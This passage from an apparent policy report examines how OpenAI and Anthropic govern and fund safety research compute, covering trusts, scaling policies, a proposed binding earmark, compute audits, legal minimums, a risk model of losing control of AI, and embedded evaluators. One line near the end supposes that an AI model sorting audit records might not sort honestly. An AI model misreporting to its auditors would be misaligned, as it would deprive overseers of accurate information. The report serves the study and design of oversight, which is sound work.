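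The list does not mention computing power, but it is not exhaustive. The Foundation could set up an alignment project and ask the company for model access, researchers and chips. This would directly help the Foundation's own work, but it would help the company's safety team only if the Foundation chose to involve it. The shared directors would also have to vote to take chips from the company they help run. Still, the arrangement gives a body outside management a contractual claim on the company's resources, which Superalignment never had.

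The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or create new shares that can vote for directors. Under the memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or control, or to losing its power to appoint directors. It must also give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. Notice does not give the attorney general a veto, and an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court. The memorandum names a San Francisco court for disputes and ends only if both sides agree. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Safety staff are not parties to the memorandum and cannot sue under it, but they could suggest questions to the office.

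Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, which supports his wider point. The committee's power to halt a single release may be easier to use, since employees would not lose their chief executive.

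### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five outside trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would gain the power to elect more of its board over time. They can now elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

Trustees choose their own successors, so executives do not appoint them. In October, the four serving trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat was empty. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz saw this as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A trustee can ask whether a team got the chips it was promised without understanding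 alignment research, but would need that understanding to judge whether the promise was large enough.

The Trust has no direct power over budgets. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing expressly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They could secure a safety budget only by electing directors who would vote for one. The Trust can also lose its board majority by failing to fill a seat. Before the listing, it had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one vacant since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally entitled to break a tie.

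The rules for amending the Trust have drawn the most criticism. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had advised Anthropic, describes three ways to amend the Trust. Trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, or trustees and directors could do so until the Trust gained its board majority. A large enough majority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. The lawyers called this last route a "failsafe" for stockholders.

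*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, argued that Anthropic had not shown the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. It also quoted the lawyers' statement that the company and certain large stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had still not published that agreement, and loops found no override in the company's certificate of incorporation.

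The stock-market listing changed who the relevant stockholders are. The seven cofounders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and public investors divide the rest. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

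This arrangement protects safety spending from impatient investors but not from the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees receive shares that can vote only on certain matters. If he is right, staff have a formal say in whether the Trust survives, which no other structure discussed here gives them. But Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. If each had one vote and overruling the Trust took two-thirds of them, blocking the change would take about 1,700 people, far more than a safety team could supply alone.

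### What a public benefit corporation must do

An ordinary company's directors have wide freedom to spend money on safety if they think it will eventually pay off. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation can go further and accept lower profits for the sake of its public purpose. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The law does not specify how much weight each deserves. It protects a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved it.

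On safety and security issues, unlike on other issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This rule would bar a director from voting to cut safety testing because it was hurting revenue, but it might allow the cut if the director's reason was that the money would do more for the mission elsewhere.

Neither duty gives employees, as employees, a right to sue. In Delaware, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Because Anthropic is now listed, ten employees with $200,000 of shares each can meet the requirement. Without the listing, they would need 2%, which would be $20 billion at a market value of $1 trillion. OpenAI remains unlisted, so its stockholders still need 2%, worth roughly $11 billion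 at the valuation in the Foundation's tax filing.

Those ten employees would probably lose, because Anthropic's directors could point to the safety research the company already does and show that they had considered the matter. A court would be unlikely to decide what percentage of compute should go to safety. Public benefit corporation status mainly helps leaders who want to spend on safety but worry about being sued for it.

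### How a release rule forces spending

A company policy that requires safety tests before release can give leadership a reason to fund the safety team, even if the policy sets no budget. Suppose leadership may not release a model until the team has finished tests that require 600 unit-weeks of compute. If the work divides easily, the tests take 12 weeks with 50 units and six weeks with 100. Leadership can therefore launch six weeks earlier, without using more compute in total, by giving the team its chips sooner. The product department, which normally competes with the safety team for chips, then has a reason to argue for the team's budget.

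Under the rule, safety work gets resources only if a launch depends on it. This excludes research on aligning much stronger models, and the pressure to fund safety work disappears if the company decides to use a model only internally. Leadership can also speed up the launch by choosing easier tests or deciding that the model is not dangerous enough for the rule to apply, and it can change the rule.

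### Anthropic's 2026 policy changes

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out dangerous levels of AI ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that system with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

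Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stronger measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

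Holden Karnofsky, who once represented Open Philanthropy on OpenAI's board, led Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the common impression that it had committed to pause even if its competitors did not. Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the meaning of the earlier promises. One thought it would be odd to write "we will delay" to mean "we will delay only if everyone else does."

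Critics also objected to the precedent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when it would be dangerous, and noted that Karnofsky had not worked there when the company made them. Whatever the merits of the new policy, the old one failed the fourth test. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. The company has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026.

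Some of the changes could help safety teams get resources. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals. These are "not hard commitments", but the company hopes they will be a "forcing function" for work that is otherwise hard to "prioritize and resource" because it conflicts with commercial priorities. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method that could defeat the company's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This is encouraging evidence that public goals attract resources, though Anthropic chooses the goals and grades its own progress.

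The policy refers to budgets most directly where it requires the designated officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" for carrying it out. Nobody has defined "sufficient", and the officer works for the company. But employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. A team that could not finish a required assessment because it lacked chips would therefore have a specific complaint to make.

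The Trust gained some power as well. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust and the board must also both approve a risk report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. The trustees can therefore block reports that rely heavily on the argument behind the policy's rewrite, until the board amends the policy again.

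*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared it had met the policy's threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress, based on what it expected from future models. The policy's plans for companies at that threshold include resource-intensive work, such as logging and analysing all critical AI development and running systematic alignment assessments, but the policy sets no amount of compute for any of it.

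On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Supporters of the rewrite can reply that Anthropic paused when it saw a reason to, even without a rigid promise. The pause also costs Anthropic sales. But leadership can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and pausing general releases does not by itself move chips from training to safety research.

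### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it sometimes struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

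Some former allies were harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it still aimed to show that a careful AI company can succeed commercially, so that others will compete on safety.

Five sources are too few to represent more than 5,000 employees, and Adler never claimed to speak for Anthropic's staff. But growth poses a problem whatever anyone's motives. A policy that relies on employees to notice and report broken promises works best when many of them care about those promises. If 100 of a company's first 200 employees joined for safety reasons, and 500 of its first 5,000 did, their number has grown fivefold but their share of the staff has fallen from half to a tenth.

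### What a binding compute earmark would need

None of these structures sets a minimum amount of compute for safety research:

| Structure | Who appoints | What it can see | What it can compel | Who can amend it | Control over a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Its own directors | Whatever shared directors see | Company appointments; reasonable resources for the Foundation | The Foundation, with notice to the states for major changes | Indirect |
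| OpenAI's safety committee | Foundation board | Everything company directors receive | Safeguards; a halt to releases | Foundation board, with notice to California | None named |
| Anthropic's Trust | Its own trustees | Briefings and risk reports | Election of most directors; outside reviews | Trustees and stockholders, or enough stockholders alone | None |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Company designates the officer | Internal risk evidence | Assessments and planned safeguards | Company board, after consulting the Trust | "Sufficient resources" |

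A company that wanted to bind itself could adopt terms like these, in which the numbers are only examples:

1. In every quarter, safety research receives at least 8% of the computing power used for research and development, adjusted for the speed of the chips.
2. Work counts only if its main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. Tests and monitoring that a launch requires come on top of the 8%, and the company may not cut them to pay for it.
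3. The head of safety research decides how to use the chips and needs nobody's approval. If that person leaves, the safety committee names a temporary replacement within a week.
4. The chips are as good as those used for the newest models, and other teams may not interrupt jobs running on them. The team also gets access to those models and permission to hire enough people to use its share.
5. The team may lend out unused hours and reclaim them at two weeks' notice.
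6. The company sends monthly usage records to the safety committee and to all safety staff.
7. If the team receives too little, it gets the missing compute plus a quarter more in the next period. Until then, the company starts no new large training run.
8. The safety committee may suspend the earmark for 30 days in an emergency. Any other change needs its consent and 90 days' notice to staff.
9. A body outside management signs the agreement and can ask a court to order the company to hand over the chips.

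Under the third clause, the team would not have to make the quarterly requests that hurt Superalignment. The seventh would make most lawsuits unnecessary, because a halt to new training runs would make executives want to correct a shortfall at once. A court case could easily outlast the research it was meant to protect. Executives would resist the seventh clause most, so the company might have to start with a milder penalty, such as a report to the whole staff.

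The ninth clause is necessary because a company cannot sue itself. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to agree by contract that certain decisions need a stockholder's consent. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are both stockholders, so each could be the other party to such a contract with its company. OpenAI could add the terms to its existing agreement to supply the Foundation with resources. At Anthropic, the directors the Trust elects could vote for a similar contract, although the trustees might first need clearer authority to enforce it.

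The fifth and eighth clauses allow some flexibility if 8% proves wrong, without letting the people who want the chips decide when to take them back. Leadership has the least reason to sign such terms when staff need them most, so the best time to seek them is when leadership needs something in return. In 2025, OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. They used that leverage to get powers over appointments and releases, but they did not get a minimum for safety compute.

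## Outside checks on the safety share: disclosure, audits and legal minimums

If the attorneys general had obtained a minimum for safety compute from OpenAI, they would also have needed a way to check that the company met it, because OpenAI keeps the records and its executives decide what to call safety work.

In November 2026 Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed that companies log how they use their chips and publish the totals, and that an outside auditor check them. Larsen and Dean mainly want to slow AI development by capping the compute that companies use to make models more capable, but the same records could show how much compute safety teams receive.

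### How the log would work

Larsen and Dean propose that each company keep a database of every job that runs on its chips. An entry for a research job would list its owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time it ran, and the code and data it used. It would also identify any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs that followed from it. Agents can now launch experiments themselves, so without these links an auditor would struggle to tell which project an experiment belonged to. For models in use, the company would record the model, the amount of text it processed and normally a transcript, unless it has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

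To allow for differences between chips, the company would convert all chip hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Suppose a safety team uses 10,000 hours on old chips while everyone else uses 30,000 hours on chips three times as fast. The safety team has used 25% of the hours but only 10% of the computing power.

The company would then sort the jobs into categories, using AI and human reviewers, and estimate how many chips stood idle. It would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

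Larsen and Dean also show how the sample disclosure described earlier would change if the company limited capabilities work to about 20% of its compute. Both sets of figures are invented illustrations:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
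| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, the share for capabilities research falls by 45 percentage points. Of those, 32 go to serving customers and only 7 to other research. A cap on capabilities research does not guarantee even those 7 points, since a company could comply by serving more customers and giving its safety teams nothing extra. Safety staff would therefore need a separate minimum for their own share.

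They would also need a separate line for safety research in the disclosure, because "other research" means research that does little to advance capabilities, which could include a study of how people use a chatbot. Lifland, who set out the general idea a week earlier, gave safety research its own category.

### Telling safety work from capabilities work

Under Larsen and Dean's rule, work counts as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, and any use of AI models to support that work.

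Westover and Sheffield, who also preferred to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little, point out that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does. They exclude some activities so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and outsiders keep access to new models. They also think it matters little how a company classifies work that needs hardly any compute.

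A strict rule makes relabelling harder, but it penalises research that serves both safety and capabilities. An automated judge of other models' work, for example, would count towards the cap on capabilities but not towards the safety minimum. Executives who had to meet both targets would be tempted to cut the judge first, even if the safety team considered it its best project. Companies could reduce this problem by reporting mixed work separately, so that readers could calculate the safety share with and without it.

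### How accurate an audit could be

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to evade it. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit error to about 6%, even when the incentive to evade is strong. That may be accurate enough to tell whether capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute or 19%, but it is less reassuring for the safety share, which is much smaller. If the error were six percentage points of all compute, a reported safety share of 11% could really be 5%.

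A company could mislabel projects, leave chips out of the log or have others do the work elsewhere. Lifland therefore wants auditors to verify how many chips the company has as well as how it uses them. If a company with 1,000 units of compute shows its auditor only 800, of which 80 go to safety, the auditor will calculate a share of 10% when the true figure is 8%. Larsen and Dean note that figures can also mislead without deliberate deception, because people adapt to whatever the company measures.

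Safety staff could help check one part of the plan, in which the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If mislabelled projects used 24% of the compute in this category, about the share of research spending that Chen and colleagues estimated Chinese companies had relabelled, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include one. If they used 5%, the chance would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and if they used 1%, it would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled, and the company's safety researchers are more likely to do so than a member of the public.

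Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the disclosure where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial filings or a new regulation. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully. The legal and finance departments might then back a safety team that complains about missing chips, because they would not want the company to publish a false figure.

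### Proposals for a required minimum

The best-known call for a minimum came before these auditing plans. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. A share of the budget covers salaries as well as chips, so a company could not meet it by reserving compute that nobody was available to use. But "ethical use" is broad enough that a company might reach a third largely through fairness tests and content filters, while doing little research on how to control much stronger models.

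The AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 that the US government set two minimums, such as 70% of a company's compute for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for capabilities. At a company with 1,000 units of compute, safety would get 250 of the 300 units available for research. Bengio's one-third share of the same 300 units would be 100.

The customer minimum would let companies keep earning money from chips they could no longer use to train stronger models. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research done under the safety minimum, to avoid having to classify it. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would then fund the work alone and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published its code and results. Researchers could ask the auditors to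 keep particular details secret, such as code that would reveal how a model works.

The group admits that too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their newest methods out of experiments they had to publish. Published safety research would also still advance capabilities to some extent. In modelling the policy, the group assumed that it would do so as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities directly. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This could produce good research, but it would not give any more compute to a company's own safety staff, who have access to its unreleased models.

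Competition with China is the most common objection to slowing American companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that slowing down may reduce overall US speed only slightly or not at all, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack also considers how this advantage could weaken, for example if export controls failed or China pooled its chips. A national minimum would at least address competition between American companies, since none could gain on the others by cutting its safety share below it.

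A legal minimum written in a hurry might be badly defined. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what it means to "pace" AI development or how to enforce it, and expects policymakers to choose a flawed version if no better one is ready. A law that required only "20% of compute for safety" would not say which compute counted or when it was due. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was more specific but still left open how much was due in each of its four years.

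Other proposals would restrict how companies use their models, not how they divide their chips. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who inspired the AI Futures Project's idea of a published safety minimum, has since argued for slowing development by blocking companies from using new models internally. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged that caps on capabilities compute would be about as good as such delays or slightly better, though ideally they would combine the two. A delay gives safety staff more time to study a model before it helps build the next one, but no additional chips.

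Dario Amodei similarly proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) requiring AI companies to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

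Amodei's plan would give safety teams time and a legal reason to exist, but it does not appear to set a minimum share of compute or money for safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises recommendations that include independent evaluation, regular risk reports and fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, but these do not appear to set a minimum either. Such a law could still increase budgets for the tests it requires, as a company's own release rule can, but not for other safety research.

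### Who should give up the chips

A company can increase its safety share by taking chips from customers or from capabilities research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare the two options.

He considers one company during the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The company starts by using 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety, and its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator tries to reduce the risk that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator may not deprive customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over the period (about two months' worth) or delay any milestone by more than a year.

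At any moment, the risk is:

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk from having a model as capable as the current one, k is the risk that comes with each increase in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by 0.69 halves all later risk. Slowing capabilities research gives S more time to grow before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the company to h for more months.

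H is the total risk over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan took a starting probability of 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and also tried 25%. In his baseline result, the extra compute for safety comes from customers, with more of it early on. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, and H falls by roughly half in both cases. If the safety share had to stay constant, the regulator could raise it from 5% to about 15%.

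Taking a percentage point from capabilities research reduces H by 25% more than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up. But it also delays the finished system by about three days, which customers would notice more if research chips could be switched to serving them as soon as the system was complete. Gan therefore compares how much each source reduces H for every unit of service that customers lose:

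| Can research chips serve customers afterwards? | Taken from customers | Taken from capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, all of them at once | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| No | 0.084 | 0.111 |

In the first case, it is better to take the chips from customers, unless capabilities research starts with more than about 64% of the company's compute. In the second case, it is better to take them from capabilities research. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. He would therefore take the chips from capabilities research, although the 73% may also include safety work and free users.

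These numbers are outputs of a model, not forecasts. Gan assumes that safety research works well, setting its productivity so that a year's pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumed, taking chips from capabilities research would reduce risk less than taking them from customers. In the baseline, he also assumes that the danger ends when the most capable system is finished and that the company carries out whatever allocation the regulator chooses. Both probabilities come from the AI Futures Project, so his results do not independently support that group's proposed minimums.

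Gan's model gives a reason to set a minimum as a share of compute instead of a fixed number of chips. Gan assumes that the pace of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute. Under that assumption, a fixed reserve, like the one OpenAI promised in 2023, would produce less safety knowledge each month as the company grew. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since some experiments need only a certain number of chips.

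### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has had the closest look inside a leading company. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

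METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) omits most of the supporting evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

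The assessment covered resources only as evidence about the speed of AI progress. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for different kinds of training, but it does not appear to have published any check on how much the safety teams received.

METR's other work at Anthropic shows how an outside reader can correct a company's account of itself. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of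 catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's warning threshold.

Five days after this review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, and METR's criticism may have contributed. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the size and framing of a survey. A company can just as easily give a flattering account of its safety share, and an evaluator with access to the private figures could correct that too.

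Anthropic has since extended METR's access. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

This arrangement could eventually cover resources, because Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measurements such as its 6% estimate for safety work. No evaluator appears to have published a check of that estimate yet.

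In mid-November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess risks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) says that each group will work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication. It does not appear to have asked any of them to check its compute budget or its 2023 pledge.

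### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The commitment to form a safety team only requires the company to assign somebody to it. The reported terms do not appear to specify how many people or how much money or compute the team must have. OpenAI's Superalignment team would have met such a requirement throughout the months when leadership was refusing its requests for chips. The companies will also hire their own auditors, who may not want to displease a client over something the accord doesn't mention.

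The standards due in January could still change this. Internal controls usually include records of whether a company did what it said it would do. If the standards required each company to record how much compute it promised its safety team and how much the team received, an auditor could check whether the company kept its promise without having to decide how much compute the team should get.

### What outside checks can do for safety staff

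A safety team in a budget dispute usually has less information than the executives it is arguing with. It knows how many chips it received, but not how many the company has or how other teams use theirs. A published and audited breakdown would give the team those figures without anyone leaking them. Board members would get them too, and could question the chief executive without relying on the chief executive's own account.

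Evaluators can also ask questions that would be risky for an employee to raise. If an evaluator reports that a team could not finish its tests because it lacked compute, leadership has to answer an outside organisation, and no single researcher has to take the blame. This works only if staff can talk to evaluators safely. After OpenAI's October dismissals, one of the three researchers said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. Agreements with evaluators should say what staff may discuss with them and bar the company from punishing staff for those discussions.

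The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating. Safety staff would then have a lot of bargaining power, because leadership would know that any of them could reveal a false report. These measures would help less at a company where only a few trusted people knew how it divided its chips.

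Outside checks depend heavily on the company's cooperation unless a law requires them. Leadership agrees to the scope, supplies the data, and can decline to renew an agreement that has become embarrassing. Evaluators also have limited capacity. Two and a half people can study one question in depth in eleven weeks, but they could not review every job at a company with more than 5,000 employees. AI tools could do much of the work of sorting the jobs, but if the model came from the company under review, the evaluators would have to be sure it was sorting honestly.

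Even a perfect audit of the safety share would miss refused requests. If one company's safety team asks for 100 units of compute and gets 40, and another's asks for 40 and gets 40, both companies will report the same amount. An auditor could tell them apart by recording how much compute each team requested, received and used. Teams might exaggerate their requests if they knew the auditor was recording them, so the auditor would also need to read a sample of the proposals. A team that asked for 100 units, received 40 and used all 40 would then have evidence of a shortage that leadership could not easily dismiss.
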